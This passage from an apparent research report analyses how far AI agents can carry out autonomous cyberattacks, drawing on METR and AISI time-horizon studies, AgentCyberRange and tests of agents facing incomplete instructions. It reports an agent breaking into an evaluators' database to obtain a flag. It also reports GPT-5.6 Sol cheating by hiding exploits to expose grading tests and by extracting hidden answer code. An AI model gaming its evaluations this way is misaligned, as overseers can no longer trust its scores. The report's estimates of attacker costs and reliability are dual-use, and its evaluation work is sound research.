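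Zhao's experiments show that lengthening a task can also make its early steps harder. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and asked it to do a multiplication and an addition at each step. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long runs. The gap appeared again in three repetitions on new problems. With another open model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap was 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task.

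The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate returned to that of a short task. An attacker might get a similar benefit by handing each stage to a fresh agent with a short summary, but only if the summary were correct. In an intrusion, nobody supplies the correct intermediate answer. These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the results show that the effect exists but not how large it would be in a leading model running an attack.

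Some of the evidence on how agents recover from errors comes from their failed runs. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs from GPT-4 and 32 from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, compared with 2 for o1, but o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 solved more tasks and its failures were on harder ones. The researchers also noticed that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information, and an intruder in an undocumented network faces both problems.

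Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They tested agents on a public set of CTFs, and the agents typically succeeded on the first try or not at all. After an error, the agents failed to debug their work or change strategy. They consistently failed challenges that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The 13 models in the report included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several smaller open models, but the summary of the CTF results doesn't separate stronger models from weaker ones.

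The best models no longer consistently fail at long planning, since the newer Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's ranges and Astra broke into hardened software. They have presumably become better at correcting themselves too, since it's hard to see how an agent could get through 32 steps without recovering from at least one failed command. But a completed range doesn't show how well an agent notices mistakes when the environment gives no sign of them.

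Software results have moved just as fast. Kwa and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, the best model in their paper, and less than a year later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The table above stops in April 2026, and METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes public models as still improving rapidly. The absolute lengths in these older studies are out of date, but the gap between what an agent can do sometimes and what it can do reliably has persisted. The 80% horizons in the table are still four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizons.

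### Errors that cannot be undone

An agent can recover from an error only if it can try again. An intruder who mistypes a command can usually correct it without consequences, but other errors are final, at least for that target. Security staff may notice the intruder and shut them out, a few wrong passwords may lock the only account they have, or a careless action may crash the machine through which they reached the network.

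Even a small share of errors that end the attack removes much of the benefit of recovery. In the 32-step example, the agent finishes 68% of the time if it can retry every failure it notices. It finishes 53% of the time if a fifth of all failures end the attack, and 37% if half do. These shares are illustrative, because the real share can't be measured on a range without defenders.

Detection also differs from other errors because a step can succeed and still give the intruder away. If each step had a 1% chance of doing so, an agent that made no technical mistakes would finish a 32-step operation only 72% of the time, and the agent with the 68% chance would finish 49% of the time. Retries add to the exposure because each is another action that somebody might notice. On an account that locks after several wrong passwords, retrying is also what makes a small error final. Detection does not always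 end the operation, because somebody has to read the alert and act on it before the intruder is done.

Mistakes are easier to undo in long software tasks than in network intrusions. A programmer, human or AI, can usually restore the last working version of a program and run its tests again, but an intruder who sets off an alarm can't restore the victim's network to how it was before. So a 12-hour horizon on software tasks probably overstates how long an agent could work inside a well-monitored network, even if it were equally skilled at both.

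An attacker who gets only one chance at a target needs a success rate much higher than 50%, and estimates of time horizons at high success rates are poor. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. For Claude Opus 4.6, the half-life model implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's fitted curve, extended to 99%, implies about 19 seconds. Ord found that the Weibull and METR curves, which fit the data about equally well, differ by a factor of 20 at 99%, and he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

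An attacker with several possible targets can accept far lower reliability. An agent that finishes 37% of its attacks when half of its failures are final would have about a 74% chance of succeeding at least once against three independent targets.

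## Experiments that change how much the agent is told

An agent may solve CTFs and still fail in a large network, perhaps because nobody told it where to look or because the network is harder to break into. Comparing the two scores can't separate these explanations. A better experiment keeps the target the same and changes only the instructions.

Such experiments are rare in security. *VAST* (2026), which presents a new way of building attack scenarios, surveyed existing benchmarks and found none with a built-in way to vary the steps leading to a flaw while keeping the flaw the same. They are more common in software engineering, where some also test whether agents notice that something is missing.

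### Three abilities behind one word

"Ambiguity" covers several different problems. An agent sent to steal a product's designs has to find where to act, decide what counts as success, and know when to stop, either because it has the designs or because the target company isn't worth more effort.

An evaluator can separately tell the agent where to act by giving it a web address, what counts as success by specifying a flag, and when to stop by instructing it to use the whole step budget. An experiment that removes only the address provides little evidence about how well an agent judges its own success or when it would give up.

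### AgentCyberRange

AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues at Fudan University released in June 2026, is the fullest experiment of this kind on cyberattack. Its web part has 15 real applications with 110 flaws. Eighteen are zero-days, 56 were already public, and the researchers planted the other 36 behind ordinary pages, so that an agent has to work through the application to reach them. The network part has eight ranges with 156 internal machines, of which only 43 lie on an intended attack path. This part mainly tests what an intruder does after getting in, though the agent usually has to break into the first machine too.

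Each task comes with one of three levels of hint, listed in the table below. In the ranges, the fullest hints name specific weaknesses, such as known flaws and the location of leaked credentials.

A program scores the runs. For a web flaw, it checks that the agent's demonstration had a real effect, such as reading a secret value from the database, and that the page matches one on the list. In a range, the agent leaves a marker file on each machine it controls. An agent gets 150 steps per web application, 500 per range, and two hours for either. The table gives the average success per run, across three runs.

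| What the agent learns | GPT-5.5 | Average of six systems |
|---|---|---|
| Web: address only | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| Web: also which pages have flaws | 32.1% | 19.3% |
| Web: also the type of each flaw | 33.0% | 20.4% |
| Ranges: entry points only | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Ranges: also the network layout | 32.5% | 13.9% |
| Ranges: also specific weaknesses | 46.3% | 23.0% |

In the web applications, telling GPT-5.5 where to look doubled its success, while telling it the type of flaw added almost nothing. Without hints, it found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page and 11% of those that were six away. Being told where to look may help partly by saving steps, since one application has 16 flaws to find in 150 steps.

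Giving agents the network layout didn't help, probably because a map doesn't show which machines are worth attacking. Liu and colleagues saw agents waste many steps on machines with no usable weakness. In one range, agents broke into a company wiki but didn't recognise its value or search it systematically for the credentials that would have given them access to the next system.

Missing information explains only part of the failures. The fullest hints removed a fifth of GPT-5.5's failures in each part of the suite, and it still missed two thirds of the web flaws when told each flaw's page and type. The tasks it still failed were too hard for it within the budget, however well they were described. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and Astra has since broken into a range with no planted flaws, so the absolute percentages are probably out of date.

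The results also varied a lot between runs. Over three runs without hints, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 web flaws (28.2%) at least once, but only 17 more than once. In the ranges, it solved 43.9% of the targets at least once in three runs. Both rates are nearly as high as those from a single run with the fullest hints, so an attacker who can retry several times has less need of hints. The variation also makes small differences unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to do worse in the ranges when it had the network layout, falling from 15.0% to 10.6%, but the percentages fit a total of 41 targets, so the drop amounts to about two targets. Its figures also leave out 12 runs that ended in refusals.

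The score leaves out some things that would matter to an attacker. Agents got no credit for finding real flaws that weren't on the list, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI image generation. They also lost no points for repeatedly setting off honeypots (decoys meant to expose intruders) and leaving warnings in the logs, although some ranges have a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

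Even at the lowest hint level, the prompt leaves little doubt about the goal. It lists the effects that count as success, gives steps for marking a captured machine, and includes the instruction "Use as much of it as possible" for the step budget. AgentCyberRange therefore measures how well agents find where to act, but not how well they would define success or decide when to stop.

CyberGym, a set of more than a thousand reproduction tasks, also has levels that differ in how much the agent is told. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses the level that provides the source code and a description of the flaw, and calls it the most realistic because a developer with a bug report has the same information. An attacker exploiting a published flaw has it too, but one looking for a new flaw has only the code. CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally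 in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026), from a Chinese AI governance centre, reports that a Fudan agent reproduced 91.2% of CyberGym's flaws. That score measures how well the agent reproduces flaws that somebody else has already found and described.

### One website or a whole domain

Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a study with Wiz, a cloud security company, that varied how precisely the agent's target was defined. The researchers built ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. When given one site at a time, the agents solved nine of the ten. The expected cost per success was under $1 for six sites and between $1 and $10 for the other three.

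The researchers then gave the agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges and asked them to find vulnerabilities anywhere in it. The agents found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much to find. They jumped between sites, tested superficial problems and often failed to follow up promising leads. The models tested were from 2025, and Irregular notes that later ones are more autonomous.

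The cost was still no more than $10 per success, but the test domain had unusually many flaws. Suppose only one site in 50 has a flaw the agent could exploit, each run costs $2, and the agent succeeds half the time when there is such a flaw. Trying every site once would then cost $200 per success, most of it spent on sites where the agent can't succeed.

The agents had flags to confirm success in both conditions. Irregular observed that without them, agents reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings, though it gives no figures. McFadyen and colleagues' experiment on immediate confirmation also suggests this, but it didn't use cyber tasks. A flag is also an imperfect definition of success. One agent that had run out of ideas for attacking a site got into the evaluators' database through a misconfiguration, found the flag there and submitted it.

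The one challenge that no agent solved required looking outside the site for its credentials, which someone had exposed in public code repositories. The agents kept attacking the site itself. They had its address, which was also a misleading hint about where to look.

Something similar happened when the researchers used an agent to investigate a real security incident. They gave it a few directories from a quick first scan, and it spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on them without success. A human investigator then ran a wider scan and found the cause, an exposed administration page, in about five minutes. This is only one case, and the comparison isn't fair because the human had already watched the agent fail, but it suggests that partial information can narrow an agent's search too much. *CTFExplorer* (2026), which puts many CTF targets in one open environment, likewise found that performance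 depends on how agents handle wrong hypotheses.

### Removing details from software tasks

The software experiments are larger and distinguish more finely between kinds of missing information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 computer tasks and six less complete versions of each, in which the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints are either vague or missing. Five models, each in four scaffolds, attempted every version, including the original, three times, for 20,160 runs in total.

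| Instructions | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The large drops for goals and context probably overstate the difficulty for some attackers. Huang and colleagues graded every run against the original task, so an agent that chose a different but reasonable reading of a vague request still failed. A thief who told an agent to find something valuable might be happy with several results. The constraints matter less to a criminal, who has fewer rules to follow but still needs to stay unnoticed, and an agent that ignores unstated rules may well be easy to detect.

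The ranking of the models also changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success with complete instructions, but on average across the incomplete versions, Sol came fourth and Luna came last. If the same holds for cyberattacks, evaluators who rely on well-specified tests could misjudge which model is the most dangerous and how dangerous it is.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an unclear target was the most damaging gap in an agent's instructions. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 system administration tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, and kept the environment fixed. When the instructions named the exact target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 8.6%, and agents acted on something they shouldn't have touched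 75.1% of the time. Making the intended action vague lowered the rate of doing only the right thing by less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Even with the vaguest targets, the agents acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the model and scaffold. The study used fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best models may have lower rates. In an intrusion, a wrong guess about the target could waste effort or set off an alarm.

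### Whether agents notice what is missing

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, made vague or contradicted three to five details in each of a set of software and database tasks. A simulated colleague would supply any of these details if the agent asked about it. Given three tries at each task, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information but only 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

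The drop is so large partly because the researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without the missing details, and because an agent had to recover all of those details to pass. An agent that asks about each of four details 60% of the time, independently, recovers all four only 13% of the time. The share of missing details that agents asked about is more informative. It ranged from 14% to 61% on database tasks and from 24% to 36% on software tasks. Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark's rankings, attributes the lower software scores to models' strong expectations about how such code usually works.

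Agents notice many gaps in a task description only after they start work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. So even a careful attacker who asks the agent beforehand what it needs to know would probably miss many of these details.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect when they deleted one or two details from software tasks, about a third of which could still be solved. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 88% to 69%, then rose to 91% when it could ask a simulated user questions, which it did in 81% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 96% to 79% and did not improve when it could ask, which it did in only 11% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When an agent asks may matter too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026),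 GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task on average, by which point an intruder might already have made an irreversible mistake.

This weakness looks fixable. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested older models, found that agents rarely asked questions unless instructed to, but that Claude Sonnet 4 regained 89% of its full-information performance when it had to ask. Pu and colleagues added a note saying that the user was waiting to answer, and the number of questions rose from 186 to 266. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a smaller model's questions, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of task. But in Huang and colleagues' tests of newer models, published in October 2026, agents still asked few questions. When instructions were incomplete, they asked in about a tenth of runs with three of the scaffolds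 and about a quarter with the fourth.

An agent inside a victim's network can't ask the victim for missing information, and its operator may not have it either. Noticing that information is missing is still useful, because the agent can then look for it instead of guessing.

### Whether an attacker can supply the missing information cheaply

Some of the most useful information is cheap to provide. Ji and colleagues say the cheapest improvement a user can make is to name the exact target. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that concrete error information helped software agents more than abstract descriptions of the goal. For a published flaw in common software, an attacker can get the technical details from a public advisory and reuse them against every victim. If it costs $1,000 of someone's time to write up the flaw, a check for success and a rule for when to give up, that comes to $5 per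 target across 200 targets.

The rule for giving up can be crude, such as a fixed budget per target, because abandoning one victim too early matters little when there are many others. Success is also easy to define for extortion, because control of enough machines is a similar goal at every company and a program can check for it much as AgentCyberRange does.

An attacker can also put some of this guidance into the scaffold. *Incalmo* (2025) separated planning from execution and added specialised helper agents, which made attacks on networks of several machines feasible when existing systems struggled with them. A developer has to build such a scaffold only once. But when Liu and colleagues tried a specialised attack agent on ranges where the general-purpose agents had failed, it failed too, again because it didn't search systematically for useful information.

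Information about the inside of a particular network is much harder to get. In AgentCyberRange, the hints that helped inside the network were specific weaknesses and the location of credentials. An outsider would normally learn these only from an insider or an earlier break-in. Espionage is also hard to specify because somebody has to know what the right designs look like, and that knowledge may be useless against the next victim.

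So a test with detailed hints can fairly measure the danger from an attacker who reuses one known flaw against many companies. It is weak evidence about the part of OpenAI's Critical level that involves an agent starting from only a high-level goal. To test that, evaluators would have to withhold both the definition of success and the location of the flaws, which neither AgentCyberRange nor the Irregular and Wiz study did.

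## Task suites timed against human experts

A success rate depends on how hard the test is, so 32% on AgentCyberRange is not comparable with 60% on another suite. METR's time horizon instead expresses an agent's ability as a length of human working time. To calculate it, METR has to know how long each task takes a skilled person, and many doubts about the method concern those times.

### How to estimate a time horizon

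The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest example that Kwa and colleagues give from the original suite is a three-second task to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute example is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer.

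METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task's human time is 2 hours. When METR has no usable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this is the case for 29% of tasks.

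The agent then attempts each task about six times without help. METR converts graded scores to pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. For a task of length t, METR's formula is

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

With natural logarithms, this is the same as P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the agent's 50% horizon and β measures how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's results, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

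Suppose an agent solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours. The odds are even halfway between these lengths on a logarithmic scale, which is at 4 hours. The odds also fall 16-fold as length rises 16-fold, so β is 1. The curve then gives these predictions:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
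| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. The horizon for a success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). If β were 2, the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 2 hours. The formula also gives a success rate for 64-hour tasks, although the January suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

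A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can keep working. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

### Whose time METR measures

The people METR times are skilled but new to the task, as a newly hired contractor would be. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters using a small set of issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintain the code. Agents did about as well as one would predict from the contractors' times, and worse than one would predict from the maintainers' times. On issues like these, an agent with an eight-hour horizon could do work that takes a maintainer between 27 minutes and an hour and a half.

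The contractor is the better comparison for much of an intrusion, because an intruder is also new to the victim's network. But a criminal group that has spent two years breaking into one brand of firewall is more like a maintainer. If an agent replaced that group, "eight hours of human work" would overstate the agent's contribution.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are too unreliable for the results to mean much. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got roughly three successful attempts per task. It paid by the hour, so slower workers earned more, and only the fastest person on each task received a bonus for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

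These are good reasons to distrust the absolute length of a horizon, but they don't support Witkin's conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark. If models go from failing most of the tasks rated at an hour to solving most of them, they have improved, even if the tasks should have been rated at 20 minutes.

Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers, because about a third of the longer tasks in the original suite appear to have public solutions. METR tested for this by leaving out the public tasks, which it puts at about 15% of the newer suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the model's high scores on them were legitimate.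 If so, a few tasks that happen to suit a model can change its horizon a lot.

### Messy tasks and tasks that need judgment

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are features of real work that tests tend to lack, such as limited resources, new problems and changing environments. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of levelling off on the messier half. Witkin points out that no model solved more than 30% of the messier half and thinks this should have been the main result. Those models are now well over a year old, so the 30% figure is out of date, but models may still do worse on messier tasks.

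Agents' performance would probably drop more in a real intrusion than it does on the messier tasks, which are still scored automatically. METR's original tasks also differ from a monitored network in three ways: none involved other agents, very few punished a single mistake, and the environments typically stayed the same unless the agent acted.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the newer tasks with checkable answers.

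Models did worse where success was harder to check. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for its research, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

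But models are improving at this kind of work too. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". METR has too few such tasks to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

A likely reason for the weaker results is that developers train models largely on work that a program can score, while a researcher may not know for months whether a new direction was worth pursuing. Neither of METR's judgment tasks resembles a cyberattack, so they are only indirect evidence about skills such as choosing a victim.

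### Cyber time horizons

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to the institute's "narrow cyber suite". The agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, using skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

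In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

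The differences between these estimates compound quickly, as the last column of the table shows.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, software, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| AISI, cyber, estimated November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, estimated February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

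AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024, close to its own figure for cyber. The two organisations used different tasks but many of the same models, so this is good evidence that the trend isn't specific to one suite. It is weaker evidence that the trend will last.

The token cap makes all these cyber horizons too short. Suppose an agent needs 400,000 tokens for every hour of expert work. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it will fail every task that takes an expert more than a little over six hours, however skilled it is. It will also fail some shorter tasks because its token use varies between attempts, and a few such failures are enough to bring its success rate below 80%.

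AISI keeps the cap partly to compare old and new models under the same conditions. Fitting a curve also requires some failures, and without the cap the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Even as a measure of progress, the capped horizon is hard to interpret. It gets longer when a model becomes more skilled, but also when a model does the same work with fewer tokens, which matters less to an attacker who can afford more. Measured growth could therefore overstate the growth in what such an attacker can do. It could also understate it, because AISI finds that recent models benefit most from larger token budgets, so the cap leaves out more of their ability than it did for older models.

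### When the tasks run out

Mythos Preview solved all six AISI tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. AISI had only a few human completion times for these six tasks.

A perfect score on six tasks leaves a lot of uncertainty. A model that could solve only 80% of such tasks would still have a 26% chance of solving all six if AISI had picked them at random. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview can do most tasks of this kind and length, but gives no upper limit on its horizon.

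METR's January suite had the same problem. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its published figure for Mythos Preview was already 17.4 hours.

When a model fails few long tasks, its horizon depends heavily on how it does on easy ones. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The fitted curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

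Cheating is another source of uncertainty. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs.

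An employer who wants working software should count these runs as failures. For someone assessing harm, they are partly evidence of ability, since breaking into a system to get an answer is close to what an attacker does. But an evaluator's test environment may be much easier to break into than the systems of a company that expects attacks.

### What the reanalyses change

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and they estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Their method predicted held-out results more accurately than METR's did.

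METR assumes that tasks get harder for AI models as the time human experts need increases. This holds fairly well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. Recent models can complete tasks far longer than that, so this flat range doesn't explain the growth in the length of tasks they can handle. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that this growth is exponential.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) focused on errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. The table combines these results with METR's checks and its comparison with maintainers.

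| Change in method | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Rate no task above 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models |
| Count failed human attempts | Up 28–47% |
| Assume people of a different typical speed | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |
| Time maintainers instead of contractors | Down by a factor of roughly 5 to 18 on METR's internal issues |

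If the factor of 2.3 also applies to the November results, a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62.

Doubling times are more stable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the number of doublings between two models stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons are growing faster than METR reports. Witkin, by contrast, thinks people with the right expertise would save the most time on long tasks, in which case growth is slower than reported.

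The choice of tasks can also change the trend. When METR moved to its January suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time measured from 2023 onward fell from 165 days to 131. Zhao counts 155 tasks that appear in both suites, so the rate can change noticeably even when the set of tasks stays largely the same.

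*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to METR's data. The models match past growth about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### From a horizon to an attack

Evaluators cannmeasure a time horizon for a whole open-ended operation, because timing people on a task requires knowing when they have finished, and an intruder looking for valuable designs has no fixed finishing point. Elapsed time is not a substitute, since a break-in that lasts six weeks may involve only a few days of work, with the rest spent waiting for an employee to log in or for an alert to be forgotten.

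A time horizon applies to the parts of an attack that someone can specify and check. For example, an expert might need eight hours to turn a published flaw into a working exploit. AISI estimates a leading model's horizon at about 14 hours for 80% success with 50 million tokens, which suggests that such a model would probably manage the exploit if the work resembles AISI's tasks. The estimate doesn't measure how well the same model would choose a victim or stay unnoticed.

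Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In January 2026, one of the main contributors to METR's time-horizon paper wrote that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done through a computer's screen than for software and research tasks. An agent that codes very well might therefore get stuck on an administration program that it has to operate by clicking.

An agent may not need a long time horizon to attack many companies. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, using one exploit against 200 companies is a short task repeated 200 times. Stealing designs from one company is a longer task, because what the agent does on the fifth day may depend on what it found on the first. Agents' horizons could therefore be long enough for widespread extortion well before they are long enough for that kind of theft.

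The trend may also be a poor guide to when agents will manage open-ended work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data that OpenAI and Google published about agents' work inside the companies. Faisal reports that Naam calculated an 80% horizon on that work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's comparison uses estimates based on the models' general benchmark scores, not METR's measurements of the models. If the companies rated tasks by how long their own staff would take, the staff's familiarity with the code could also explain much of the difference.

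If open-ended work shortens horizons by a factor of 33 to 41 compared with well-specified tasks, and horizons on both double every 3.6 months, open-ended work would lag by a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half. METR's 2025 results are consistent with a constant lag, because models improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks.

Naam's data suggest that the lag is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from one company are weak evidence that the difference will last, but if it does, extrapolating from the 3.6-month doubling time will make agents that can run a whole attack seem closer than they are.

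## Software work judged by people who would use it

If well-specified tests leave out something that matters in practice, a program and an expert grading the same work should disagree. Researchers have made this comparison mostly in software, where the maintainers who decide which changes go into a project can judge an agent's code by the standard they apply to everyone else's.

### Code that passes its tests

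In August 2025, METR made an early comparison of test results with human review, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that newer ones have long overtaken. METR's *Research Update* describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects that had each taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed all of the developers' hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be added to the project without changes.

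Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two were brittle, verbose or otherwise hard to maintain. One of the four didn't perform its main function properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing submission, about a third of the time the original work took.

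These are tiny numbers, and both projects have hundreds of contributors and stricter standards than most software. The reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers either.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with better judges. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches were attempts at problems in SWE-bench Verified, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch, and asked them to overlook missing tests.

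Maintainers disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even with this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' corrected scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the correction.

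The maintainers rejected some patches for their style and others because they broke something else or failed to fix the problem. They also estimated how close each patch was to acceptable. Counting every patch above 80% as a pass hardly changed the result, so their objections weren't only about minor flaws.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after hearing the objections. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence of a widening gap. The difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, and it shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

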